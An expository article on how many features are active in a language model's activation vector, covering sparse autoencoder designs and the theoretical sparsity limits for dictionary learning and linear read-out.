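# How Many Features Are Active in a Language-Model Activation: Estimates and the Sparsity Limits of Dictionary Learning

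## What it means to count the features active in one activation

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, and at each of its layers, the model holds a list of d numbers called an activation vector. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, often describe this vector as a sum of a few *features*. A feature is a direction in the d-dimensional space that stands for some property of the text, such as its language or subject, and a model may have millions of them. This description doesn't specify how many features the sum contains at a typical token, and researchers can't look the number up because training a model produces no list of its features. The methods they use to find features assume that the number is small, and mathematicians have proved such methods correct only when it is below certain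 limits.

Most vectors that researchers study for this purpose come from the residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads and adds to. Its dimension d varies by model and is 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that interpretability researchers often use.

### One token as a sum

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, take the token "Canada" as their example. They would expect its activation vector to be a sum of vectors for "country", "North America", "starts with C", "noun" and perhaps some others. In symbols,

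x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ = Az.

Here x is the activation vector, each aᵢ is the direction of one feature, and zᵢ is the strength of that feature at this token. The m directions are the columns of the matrix A, called the dictionary. At the token "Canada", the strengths of "country" and "noun" are above zero, while those of "French poetry" and nearly all other features are presumably zero. A vector z with at most k non-zero entries is called k-sparse.

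This notation is close to that of Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They define a feature as a function that assigns a number to every text, so "is about dogs" is a feature whether or not any model represents it. The count here includes only the features that the model represents in x.

If m were no larger than d, the model could give every feature a direction perpendicular to all the others. The inner product of x and aᵢ would then equal zᵢ exactly (for directions of length one), however many features were active. But language models seem to need far more features than they have dimensions. A dictionary with m larger than d is *overcomplete*, and its directions cannot all be perpendicular. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that models use many nearly perpendicular directions instead, which works as long as few of the features are active together.

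Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, draws five features in a plane, with directions that form a regular pentagon. When features 1 and 2 both fire with strength 1, the inner product of the activation with direction 1 is 1.31. The extra 0.31 is interference from feature 2, whose direction lies 72° away. Further arithmetic on the same pentagon shows that if features 1 and 3 fire instead, the read-out for feature 1 drops to 0.19. If all five fire equally, their vectors cancel and the activation is zero, as if nothing had fired. Interference is severe in two dimensions, while a space with thousands of dimensions has room for enormous numbers of directions that barely overlap. The small overlaps still add up as more features fire, so the number active at once matters as well as the number stored.

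Levine also points out that recovering z from x is much easier when A is known. Researchers studying a trained language model have only a large set of activation vectors, from which they must infer the directions and strengths together, a task known as dictionary learning.

### Sparse autoencoders and L0

The usual tool for the task is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on activation vectors collected from the language model. It descends, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, from decades of work on sparse coding, much of which began with models of vision in the brain. An SAE has one hidden layer, usually much wider than d, and the units of that layer are its latents. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list s of latent strengths:

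s = σ(E(x − b) + c).

It subtracts an offset b, multiplies by a matrix E with one row per latent, adds a second offset c, and applies a non-linear function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from whatever remains:

x̂ = Ds + b.

The columns of D form the SAE's dictionary and estimate the directions in A. Training adjusts all the matrices and offsets to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Most recipes add a small extra loss term to revive dead latents, which have stopped firing. L0 is the number of non-zero entries in s, averaged over tokens.

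Squared error alone doesn't keep an SAE's L0 low, so every design has to limit it somehow. The early SAEs add a penalty to the loss. L0 changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient for training, so trainers instead penalise the L1 norm, the sum of the latent strengths, multiplied by a coefficient λ. This penalty also shrinks the latent strengths. Suppose a feature has true strength t, and one latent of unit length, with strength s, points exactly along it. Minimising (t − s)² + λs gives s = t − λ/2. The penalty therefore understates every active feature by λ/2 and sets any feature weaker than that to zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a study from OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) list this shrinkage among their reasons for dropping the L1 penalty.

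JumpReLU SAEs keep a penalty but change the function σ. Each latent has its own learned threshold, and σ sets inputs below it to zero and passes inputs above it through unchanged. The penalty is designed to approximate a count of active latents. In the version that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use, each latent contributes the hyperbolic tangent of its scaled strength, which is zero for an inactive latent and levels off at one for a strong one. The trainer still controls L0 only indirectly, by trying values of λ until the average is near the target. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, object that this search takes a lot of compute and that earlier comparisons used SAEs with quite different sparsity.

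TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty. For each activation vector, σ keeps the k largest latents and sets the others to zero, so L0 equals the chosen k. (This k is a setting of the SAE, distinct from the k used for the sparsity of z.) Bussmann and colleagues introduced BatchTopK, which applies the same rule to a whole batch. With their batch size of 4,096 vectors and k = 32, the SAE keeps the 131,072 largest latent values in the batch, so some tokens can use many more latents than others. After training, when there is no batch to compare against, they replace the rule with a fixed threshold, which they estimate by averaging the smallest surviving value in each of a number of batches. Because the threshold is fixed, the average number of active latents can differ from k on text unlike the training text.

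### The trainer's L0, the model's own count, and the k of a theorem

People use "sparsity" to mean the L0 of an SAE, the number of features active in the model, or an assumption in a proof. Much confusion about how sparse language models are comes from treating these as the same thing.

Researchers mostly choose the L0 of a trained SAE. Bussmann and colleagues, for example, trained SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small with 16, 32 and 64 active latents per token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observe that most published work treats L0 as a neutral choice that trades sparsity against reconstruction error, with no value more correct than another.

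They argue that there is a correct L0, which they call the *true L0* and define as the average number of the model's own features that fire per token. They can know it in synthetic data, where they choose the features and how often each one fires, but not in a real language model. They argue that the difference matters because an SAE with the wrong L0 learns directions that blend several features, so the trainer's choice of L0 affects the dictionary as well as the count.

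In theorems such as those of Garg and colleagues, k is the maximum number of nonzero entries allowed in any z, whereas true L0 is an average and can be well below that maximum. One of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy data sets has five features that each fire with probability 0.4, for a true L0 of 2. If those features fired independently, about 32% of the vectors would contain three or more of them, and a theorem about 2-sparse vectors would not apply to those vectors. About 1% would contain all five, so a theorem that covered all the data would need k = 5. Some proofs in dictionary learning assume random sparsity patterns and allow an occasional dense vector, but they still need some control over how far the count strays from its mean.

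### Conventions behind any count

Even with the model's own features as the target, "how many are active" has no single answer until one settles a few matters.

The number of active features varies from token to token. Bussmann and colleagues plotted the number of latents per token for a BatchTopK SAE and found that it ranged from one to more than 80. The peak at the low end came from the marker that opens each text, where the model has nothing to represent yet. The architecture in *SoftSAE* (2026) learns how many latents to use for each input, and this number closely tracks the complexity of the text. An average over all tokens hides this variation, and researchers who sample different text will get different averages.

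The number of active features also seems to depend on position in the text. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary, at successive positions in text samples. It rose steadily with position in both models they tried but stayed almost flat for a control signal without the same temporal structure. They treat intrinsic dimension as an approximation of the number of concepts needed to explain an activation, and conclude that this number grows as context accumulates. This is plausible but not certain, because they measured variation across many texts at each position. That variation could grow because the texts diverge from one another, even if no single token carries more features. If they are right, counts from the short passages on which researchers often train SAEs (64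 tokens for Gao and colleagues, at most 128 for Bussmann and colleagues) will be too low for long documents.

A count can also include either all the features present at a token or only those that are new there. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE adds about 20 new activations at each token but reconstructs the vector from a state that also carries over activations from earlier tokens. That state has more non-zero entries on average, and it would be honest to report either number.

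The count also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. Bussmann and colleagues call a latent active if its value is above zero, but the architecture has already removed the small values by then. The λ/2 of the L1 penalty is one such cut-off, and the JumpReLU threshold is another. Under TopK, the cut-off depends on the activations of the other latents. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) describes how a latent near the boundary can drop out when someone rephrases a sentence, because other latents now outrank it, even though the activation still contains the evidence for it. Theorems can have a similar cut-off. Garg and colleagues require a read-out to recover each feature's strength to within an error ε, so a feature weaker than ε is indistinguishable from an absent one. If a model has a few strong features at each token and many faint ones, the count could vary widely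 depending on the cut-off.

The count probably depends most on the choice of dictionary. The dictionary above gives at least four features at "Canada", while one with a single direction for that token gives one and reconstructs the vector just as well. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one latent each by covering the whole space with directions, but it would be useless. At the opposite extreme, any d independent directions can reconstruct any d-dimensional activation if all d may be active, so reconstruction becomes trivial as L0 approaches d. Between these extremes, the count depends on the dictionary's width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a toy model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, then trained SAEs with only 25 latents, enough for half of the features. The right L0 for those SAEs was 7.6.

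An SAE can also undercount active features by merging them. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, in *A is for Absorption* (2024), trained a BatchTopK SAE on synthetic data in which one general feature was the parent of a more specific one. The specific feature's latent absorbed part of the general feature's direction, and the general latent no longer fired correctly when both features were present. In the running example, a "Canada" latent would absorb "starts with C". Merging uses one fewer active latent, so training at a fixed L0 favours it, and the SAE's count falls below the number of active features in the data. The count can also be too high. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that an encoder computes its code in one pass, whereas classical sparse coding optimises the code for each vector separately, so the encoder's code may not be the best sparse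 code for the dictionary.

All of this assumes that each feature is a single direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge work that found concepts arranged in a circle, which requires two dimensions. Whoever is counting must again decide whether such a circle is one feature or two.

### Where the number could fall

The theoretical limits of dictionary learning depend on how k compares with d. The first algorithms with proven guarantees require k to be at most about √d (the square-root threshold), and later ones allow k to be nearly d (near-linear sparsity), both up to logarithmic factors. For Gemma 2 2B, √d is 48, but this is only a rough threshold because the theorems leave constant factors open.

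People training SAEs have tended to choose L0 values near √d, where d is the dimension of the activation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an L0 below 100 is very common among openly available SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues used three settings for GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, and these lie on both sides of its √d of about 28. The trainers chose these values, and the actual number of active features could be higher or lower. If it is below √d, even the oldest guarantees for dictionary learning may apply, provided their other conditions hold. Levine warns that those conditions may not hold, since real features tend to occur together. If the number is between √d and nearly d, only later algorithms have proofs. Above that, no such guarantee covers a dictionary learned from activations, and the activation is hardly sparse in any useful sense.

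## Theory: how sparse the data must be for a dictionary to be recovered

The proofs behind these limits on k come mostly from signal processing and theoretical computer science, and most predate the use of SAEs on language models. Some theorems are about whether the data determine the dictionary at all, and others are about whether an algorithm can find it in a reasonable time. The limit on k can be very different in the two cases.

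### A known dictionary

Suppose first that A is known and only z, the strengths at one token, is unknown. If the activation x had two different k-sparse codes z and z′, then A(z − z′) would be zero. Since z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, some set of 2k or fewer columns of A would be linearly dependent. So if every set of 2k columns is linearly independent, no activation can have two k-sparse codes.

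Nobody can check every set of 2k columns in a large dictionary, but Donoho and Elad showed in 2003 that the overlaps between pairs of columns are enough for a guarantee. Let all columns have length one, and let M be the largest absolute inner product between any two of them. Suppose that s columns satisfy c₁a₁ + … + cₛaₛ = 0, numbered so that c₁ is the largest coefficient in size. The inner product of this sum with a₁ is also zero. Its first term is c₁, and each of the other s − 1 terms is at most M|c₁| in size, so they can cancel the first only if (s − 1)M ≥ 1. A dependent set therefore has at least 1 + 1/M columns, and a k-sparse code is unique whenever

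k < (1 + 1/M)/2.

A dictionary is μ-incoherent if M is at most μ/√d, and the bound is then about √d/(2μ). Two random directions in d dimensions typically have an inner product of about 1/√d, and if M were that small, the bound would be about √d/2. An overcomplete dictionary can't do much better under this bound, because once m is several times d, some pair of directions must overlap by nearly 1/√d however carefully one places them. A random dictionary does worse, because the pair that overlaps most determines M. With d = 10,000 and a million random directions, the typical overlap is 0.01 but the largest is about 0.07, so the guarantee covers only about 7 active features instead of 50.

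For some dictionaries, uniqueness fails near √d. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2014) lists a dictionary of spikes and sine waves among the incoherent ones. Take d = 16, with 16 spikes (vectors with a single non-zero coordinate) and 16 complex waves, all scaled to length one. Four evenly spaced spikes of strength 1 add up to the same vector as four of the waves at strength 1. That vector therefore has two 4-sparse codes, and the vector alone cannot determine which is correct.

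Such coincidences occur only in dictionaries with special structure. In a generic dictionary, such as one with random columns, every set of d columns is independent, so codes are unique for any k up to d/2. With d = 10,000, this allows 5,000 active features, compared with 7 under the pairwise bound. The d/2 limit guarantees that the sparsest code is unique, but finding that code is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Efficient methods work for k up to roughly d/log(m/k) if A has the restricted isometry property, meaning that multiplying by A nearly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse vector. Random dictionaries have this property.

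### An unknown dictionary, and how much data determines it

Dictionary learning has to infer A as well. Reordering the columns along with their strengths, or flipping the sign of a column and its strengths, leaves every activation unchanged, so the theorems guarantee recovery of the columns only up to order and sign.

An older argument for uniqueness requires every possible set of k features to appear in k + 1 samples. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, point out that this takes (k + 1)(d choose k) samples for d features. With d = 100 and k = 5, that is about 450 million. They proved that far fewer suffice when A is square and invertible, with exactly d features. In their model, each feature is active independently with probability θ, so k averages θd, and each strength comes from a symmetric distribution without heavy tails. On the order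 of d log d samples then determine the dictionary with high probability. For d = 100, that is a few hundred, ignoring constants. The result holds even when θ is a small constant, so the average number of active features can grow in proportion to d.

They stack p samples as the columns of a matrix X = AZ, so each row of Z contains one feature's strength across all the samples. A combination of two or more rows is non-zero on more samples than one row alone, so the true rows are the sparsest vectors in the space they span. Because A is invertible, the rows of X span the same space. Finding the sparsest vectors in the row space of X would therefore recover the features.

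Finding them directly is a hard search, so Spielman and colleagues replace the count of non-zero entries with the L1 norm, as early SAEs do. They pick a sample r and choose the vector w that minimises ‖wᵀX‖₁ subject to rᵀw = 1, which rules out w = 0. This is a linear program, so a computer can solve it quickly. Repeating it with many choices of r yields candidate rows, and a greedy step keeps the sparsest linearly independent ones. With Gaussian strengths, the method recovers every row if θ is at most a constant over √(d log d), given somewhat more than d² log² d samples. Using the sum of two samples for r raises the limit on θ to order 1/√d, or k of order √d, and removes the need for Gaussian strengths.

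Spielman and colleagues also proved that their method fails only slightly above this. If the program isolates the strongest feature of the chosen sample, the L1 norm is about θp/√(log d). If it spreads its weight over all the features active in that sample, the norm is about p/√d. Once θ exceeds a multiple of √(log d/d), which corresponds to k of about √(d log d), spreading gives the smaller norm and the program returns a mixture. They also proved that the data determine a square dictionary for k proportional to d, so the failure near √d is a limit of the algorithm.

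Their simulations used only d between 10 and 60 and k between 1 and 10, so they can't show where the boundary lies in high dimensions. The best variant solved almost every case except those with d = 10 and k of 6 or more. It succeeded at d = 60 with k = 10, which is above √60. The more serious restrictions are that the method allows no noise and requires the dictionary A to be square, which excludes superposition.

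### Where the square root comes from

Arora, Ge and Moitra gave a polynomial-time algorithm for recovering incoherent dictionaries with more features than dimensions. In dictionary learning, both A and the strengths are unknown, and solving for one usually requires knowing the other. They avoid this circular problem by first working out which samples share a feature, which they can do without knowing any of the features.

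Their test is the inner product of two samples. If x = Az and x′ = Az′, then

⟨x, x′⟩ = Σ zₚz′_q⟨aₚ, a_q⟩,

where p runs over the k features active in x and q over the k active in x′. Suppose all active strengths are +1 or −1. A feature that is active in both samples contributes a term of size 1, since the inner product of aₚ with itself is 1. Every other term is at most μ/√d in size, and there are about k² of them. If they all had the same sign they could add up to k²μ/√d. To keep this below 1/2, so that a threshold of 1/2 separates the two cases, k must be below about d^(1/4).

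If the signs are random, the terms partly cancel, and a sum of k² of them is typically only √(k²) = k times the size of one term, or kμ/√d. A single shared feature stands out as long as this sum is well below 1, so k must be well below √d/μ.

With d = 10,000 and μ = 1, two samples with 10 active features each have 100 cross terms of size at most 0.01. With random signs these add up to about 0.1, so a shared feature is easy to detect. At k = 100 there are 10,000 cross terms, and their sum is typically about 1, as large as the signal from a shared feature. Bounding this noise for all pairs of samples at once adds a logarithmic factor, so the condition becomes kμ < √d/(C log d) for a large constant C.

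The test shows that two samples share a feature but not which one. The algorithm draws a graph with the samples as nodes and an edge wherever the inner product exceeds 1/2 in absolute value. It then takes three connected samples and counts the other samples that have edges to all three. If the three share one feature, any other sample containing that feature will usually count, and a fraction k/m of all samples contain it. If they share none, another sample can still have edges to all three through different features, with probability of order k⁶/m³ + k³/m². These cases are distinguishable when k is below about m^(2/5), and tests on larger groups of samples raise the exponent towards 1/2. It can't go beyond 1/2 because two random samples share k²/m features on average, so once k reaches √m, any pair is likely to share a feature by chance and an edge gives little information. For a dictionary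 with many more features than dimensions, √m is well above √d, so the incoherence condition is the stricter limit on k.

After the algorithm gathers all samples that contain a given feature, it sorts them by the sign of that feature and averages those with the same sign. The other features have random signs, so their contributions average out, leaving that feature's direction.

The full bound is k ≤ c·min(√d/(μ log d), m^(1/2−η)), where η is any positive number and c is a small constant that depends on η. The nonzero strengths must have mean zero and absolute values between 1 and a constant C, and they must be independent once the set of active features is fixed. Features may be mildly correlated, in that the chance of any small group being active together can exceed the product of the separate chances by at most a constant factor. The algorithm also tolerates substantial Gaussian noise.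 It runs in polynomial time, but it needs at least m²/k² samples, which is ten billion for a million features and k = 10, and its running time grows as the square of the number of samples.

The strengths of language-model features are usually taken to be zero or positive, so they don't have the random signs the proof assumes. Subtracting one sample from another can fix this, because the difference A(z − z′) has symmetric strengths and at most 2k active features. If features occur independently, the signs in the difference are independent too. But features that tend to occur together will tend to come from the same sample and so have the same sign, which breaks the independence the proof needs. Arora, Ge and Moitra also have a version that drops the assumption about signs and allows much more correlation, but it works only for k up to about d^(1/4).

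Agarwal and colleagues published algorithms for incoherent overcomplete dictionaries at about the same time. According to Arora, Ge and Moitra, one of the Agarwal papers requires independent strengths of +1 or −1. They say the other proves that alternating minimisation, which updates A and the strengths in turn, converges to the right dictionary from a good starting point. The two papers limit k to d^(1/4) or d^(1/6).

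### Algorithms for denser data

The next group of results pushed k close to d, each at some cost in running time, accuracy or assumptions.

*More algorithms for provable dictionary learning* (Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2018; circulated since 2014) allows k up to d/polylog(d), meaning d divided by some power of its logarithm. An active feature raises the values of the data coordinates where its direction has large entries, and a small set of these coordinates can together rise enough to reveal the feature. The algorithm tries all sets of coordinates up to a certain size, so it takes quasipolynomial time, in which the exponent itself grows with a power of log d. For instance, a running time of d raised to the power log₂ d is about 10³⁰ steps at d = 1,000. The features must be independent, or nearly so, but their strengths can all be positive, which suits language models better than random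 signs do.

The main assumption is that features are "individually recoverable", meaning that each has a sizeable effect on some coordinates and any two share only a few of those. This is natural for images, where the coordinates are pixels (the paper's term for coordinates). It is less natural for the residual stream, which a model's layers read through matrix multiplications that give no single coordinate a special role. The assumption fails if each feature direction is spread thinly over all coordinates.

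Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2014), in *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method*, need neither this assumption nor incoherence. Their method uses the average of ⟨x, u⟩^q over the samples, where u is a unit direction and q is a fairly high even number. If u is a feature's direction, ⟨x, u⟩ is usually small but occasionally large, when the feature is active. The high power amplifies these rare large values, so the average is high. For most other directions, ⟨x, u⟩ is a sum of many small contributions and is rarely large, so the average is lower. Suitably scaled, the average is close to Σ⟨aᵢ, u⟩^q, where the aᵢ are the feature directions, and the approximation error shrinks as the data become sparser. This sum peaks at the feature directions.

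The remaining difficulty is finding the peaks. The error is small compared with the peaks but can exceed the average's value at a typical u, so it may create many false peaks, and simply climbing uphill is unlikely to work. The sum-of-squares method replaces the search with a much larger convex problem, which has no false peaks. When m is proportional to d, the method runs in polynomial time for k up to d^(1−δ), with any fixed δ > 0. The exponent of the polynomial grows as δ shrinks or as the required accuracy rises. When k is a small constant fraction of d, the method takes quasipolynomial time. The theorem guarantees only a fixed accuracy, such as a squared cosine of 0.99 with the true direction. Barak and colleagues describe their algorithm as efficient only in the theoretical, asymptotic sense.

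In 2016, Ma, Shi and Steurer gave a faster version of the method. It takes polynomial time even when k is nearly as large as d, provided that m is proportional to d and the target error is constant.

Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan (2018), in *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports*, used an approach closer to Arora, Ge and Moitra's and raised the limit on k above √d in polynomial time without sum-of-squares. When the sets of active features are random, their bound on k is about d^(2/3), divided by logarithms and by powers of μ and of m/d. They were mainly concerned with sets that aren't random. In their semirandom model, an adversary picks the active features in most samples, and only a small share of the samples have random sets. The strengths still have random signs. Their algorithm recovers the dictionary in this setting for k up to about √d, again with corrections.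 This bound does not get worse as the random share shrinks, but the algorithm needs more samples.

Novikov and White (2022), in *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime*, revived the comparison of samples for data with k well above √d. In this range, the inner product of two samples depends only slightly on whether they share a feature, so the algorithm combines this weak signal over a huge number of samples. For a sample xⱼ, it computes the average of ⟨xⱼ, xᵢ⟩²xᵢxᵢᵀ over all other samples xᵢ, a covariance matrix that gives more weight to samples resembling xⱼ. The weighting slightly increases the variance along the features active in xⱼ. After the algorithm removes the part that comes from the ordinary covariance, the top k eigenvectors approximately span the subspace of those features.

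The method finds single features by intersecting these subspaces. With m = 100,000 and k = 1,000, two samples share 10 features on average but three share only 0.1, so an intersection of three subspaces will quite often contain exactly one feature. Two further steps determine which features are active in each sample and with what sign, then use averaging to make the estimated directions more accurate. The error goes to zero as the number of samples grows, unlike in the guarantees of Barak and colleagues.

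The theorem allows k = d/log^(6+2η)(d), where η is a small positive number, and m larger than d by slightly more than log²(d). The dictionary must behave like a random one, with small inner products, the restricted isometry property and columns spread evenly over all directions. The active features in each sample must be a uniformly random set of size k, and their strengths must be symmetric and bounded away from zero. Near the largest allowed k, the algorithm needs about d⁴ samples and d¹⁰ steps. For d = 1,000 this is again 10³⁰ steps, which is impractical even though the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

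With natural logarithms and all constants set to one, d/log⁶(d) is less than 1 until d reaches about 24 million, and it doesn't exceed √d until d is around 10²⁰. The theorem describes how the limit grows as d goes to infinity, so it doesn't give a numerical limit for any dimension in use. The constants in the proof may well be pessimistic.

### Whether the limit belongs to the methods or to the problem

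The √d limit applies only to particular methods. Spielman and colleagues had already shown that the data determine a square dictionary even when k is well above √d. Sun and colleagues later gave a polynomial-time algorithm for square dictionaries with k proportional to d, though Novikov and White report that its guarantee requires far more than d⁸ samples. The algorithms above also recover overcomplete dictionaries in polynomial time with k above √d.

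The earlier methods stop there because they compare pairs of samples. If each sample has k active features, comparing two samples produces about k² interfering terms, which add up to roughly k/√d when the signs are random. Comparing one sample with a true feature direction produces only k interfering terms, which typically add up to √(k/d), and this stays small until k is close to d. A correct direction is therefore easy to recognise at sparsity levels where comparing two samples fails.

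Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan turned this observation into a test that takes the inner product of a candidate direction with many samples and examines the histogram. For a true feature direction, most values cluster near zero, with separate clusters near +1 and −1 from the samples where the feature is active. Any other direction gives a different histogram. The test works for k up to d/polylog(m), and in principle one could apply it to a fine grid of directions covering the whole sphere. This search would take exponential time, but it proves that the data contain the necessary information. Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues likewise treat √d as a fundamental limitation "of the technique" used in the early algorithms, which needs two random samples to share at most a few features.

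Tillmann (2014), in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, proved that finding the dictionary that gives the sparsest codes for an arbitrary set of vectors is NP-hard, even for square dictionaries. Getting close to the best sparsity is also hard, under a slightly stronger but widely believed assumption about computation. This is compatible with the positive results above because Tillmann's theorem covers the worst possible data, including vectors that no sparse process produced, while the positive results assume that the data came from a sparse model with a good deal of randomness. Whether they apply to activations depends on how closely activations fit such a model.

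### Features that occur together

The algorithms' assumptions probably fit language models worst on co-occurrence. Most of the algorithms assume that features are active more or less independently, and Barak and colleagues explain why some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose two features are always active together, with independent Gaussian strengths. Rotating both directions by the same angle within the plane they span gives another dictionary that would produce data with exactly the same distribution, so no algorithm could tell the two dictionaries apart, however sparse the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the same point about SAEs, that a reconstruction objective can't reliably separate features that always co-occur without further assumptions.

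Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan proved that the dictionary is identifiable for k up to d/polylog(m) if every set of three features is active together in at least a small share of the samples. They also constructed an example in which every pair occurs together but not every triple, and two different dictionaries fit the data. A language model with a million features would have about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ triples. A token with 100 active features covers about 160,000 of them, so seeing each triple once would take at least a trillion tokens, even with no repeats. Many triples, such as a feature for Portuguese legal text with one for Python syntax and one for birdsong, may never occur. The triple condition is sufficient and the counterexample is a special construction, so a dictionary may still be identifiable when the data violate the condition, but the theorem does not guarantee this for any k.

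### Theorems about sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers train SAEs rather than run any of the algorithms described so far, and a proof that another algorithm recovers the dictionary at k = √d doesn't show that SAE training does.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reaches a negative conclusion about SAEs in the general case, but offers extreme sparsity as a possible explanation for why they sometimes work well anyway. It proves that, as the chance of any feature being inactive approaches 1, the SAE with the lowest loss recovers the true features, provided it has enough latents. This solution is unique apart from reordering and spare latents. In that limit, almost every activation has at most one active feature. The proof also requires that no two feature directions have a positive inner product, so that when a single feature is active, every other latent receives a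 zero or negative input, which the non-linear function sets to zero. But a d-dimensional space has room for at most 2d such directions, far fewer than superposition supposes. The theorem also does not cover the token "Canada", which has four or more active features.

*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025), which uses SAEs to look for reasoning patterns in language models, relies on a theorem with a milder condition. The theorem assumes k < c/M for some constant c, where M is again the largest cosine between two dictionary directions. This is the Donoho–Elad condition up to the constant, and for nearly random directions it means k must be below a multiple of √d.

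The study reports that real activations comfortably meet the condition. However, nobody can observe the true dictionary, so the check uses the SAE's own directions and count of active latents, on the grounds that its reconstruction error is low. This is weak evidence, because whoever trains the SAE largely controls the number of active latents, and a low reconstruction error doesn't show that the SAE's directions are the model's. A single pair of directions with a cosine of 0.5 would also be enough to reduce the condition to k < 2c.

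The table gives the limits on k. It omits constants and minor logarithmic factors where the theorems don't specify them. "Random signs" refers to the various assumptions that strengths are symmetric around zero.

| Result | Largest k | Running time | Dictionary | Active features and strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donoho and Elad, A known | (1 + √d/μ)/2 | uniqueness only | μ-incoherent | any |
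| Generic dictionary, A known | d/2 | uniqueness only | every d columns independent | any |
| Spielman and colleagues, uniqueness | a constant fraction of d | uniqueness only | square, invertible | independent, random signs |
| Spielman and colleagues, algorithm | √d | polynomial | square, invertible | independent, random signs |
| Arora, Ge and Moitra | min(√d/(μ log d), m^(1/2−η)) | polynomial | overcomplete, μ-incoherent | mildly correlated, random signs |
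| Agarwal and colleagues | d^(1/4) or d^(1/6) | polynomial | overcomplete, incoherent | ±1 strengths in one paper, a good starting point in the other |
| Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues | d/polylog(d) | quasipolynomial | individually recoverable features | nearly independent, strengths may be positive |
| Barak and colleagues | d^(1−δ), or a small constant fraction of d | polynomial, or quasipolynomial for the constant fraction | m proportional to d, no incoherence | no strongly correlated pairs, random signs, constant error |
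| Ma, Shi and Steurer | nearly d | polynomial | m proportional to d | similar to Barak and colleagues, constant error |
| Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, random sets | d^(2/3) | polynomial | incoherent, restricted isometry | random sets, random signs |
| Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, semirandom | √d | polynomial | incoherent | mostly arbitrary sets, random signs |
| Novikov and White | d/log^(6+2η)(d) | polynomial, about d⁴ samples | random-like, m slightly above d log²(d) | uniformly random sets, random signs |
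| *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* | about 1 | describes the SAE with the lowest loss | no positive inner products, so m at most 2d | almost always at most one active feature |

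## Theory: how many features can be active at once and still be read out

Only researchers have to solve the dictionary-learning problem of inferring feature directions from activations. The model doesn't, because training fits each layer's weights to the vectors that earlier layers produce. But later layers do have to read the strength of one feature from a vector that also contains many others, which separately limits k, the number of features active at a token. If k is too large, later layers can't recover the features, and storing them doesn't help the model.

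How large k can be depends on how a layer reads the features. Garg and colleagues separate two claims that people often conflate. *Linear representation* means that x = Az, as assumed so far. *Linear accessibility* means that each feature also has a read-out vector bᵢ whose inner product with x is within some error ε of the true strength zᵢ. Linear accessibility does not in general follow from linear representation, and it can require many more dimensions. A 2022 paper on superposition by Elhage and colleagues had assumed that it does follow.

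### Reading with any algorithm

Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that Candès, Tao, Donoho and others developed in the 2000s, covers the case where the reader knows A and may run any algorithm on x. Its standard method, basis pursuit, returns the code z′ with the smallest L1 norm among those satisfying Az′ = x. For a suitable A, this recovers every k-sparse z exactly, and such matrices exist when d is at least a constant times k log(m/k).

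"Suitable" refers to the restricted isometry property from the previous section, and Levine gives the exact requirement. For every vector v with at most 2k non-zero entries,

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Av‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖², with δ < 1/√2.

By the argument in the previous section, the left-hand inequality rules out a second k-sparse code for x. The bound on δ also guarantees that z has the smallest L1 norm of any code for x, so a convex program can find z without searching through sets of features.

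The theorem does not specify the constant. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) varied d in simulations with many values of m and k, and found that recovery began to succeed at about d = 2k ln(m/k). For Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions and a dictionary of 32,768 features, this gives a k of about 230. The simulations had no noise, and real feature directions may make recovery harder than random ones do.

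Basis pursuit solves an optimisation problem for every activation x, while a neuron in the next layer takes a single inner product with x, adds an offset and applies a simple function. Most of the theory of read-out is about what this simpler computation can do.

### Reading with one inner product

Let all directions have length one, and read feature i with its own direction, so that bᵢ = aᵢ. The result is

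⟨aᵢ, x⟩ = zᵢ + Σ zⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩,

where the sum runs over the other active features. Each overlap is about 1/√d in size, or 0.02 for Gemma 2 2B. With 100 other features at strength 1, the interference is about 2.1 if all the overlaps have the same sign, twice as large as the signal. If the signs are random, most of it cancels and about 0.21 remains. In general the interference is k/√d in the worst case and √(k/d) in the typical case, so the limits on k are again roughly √d and nearly d, as in dictionary learning.

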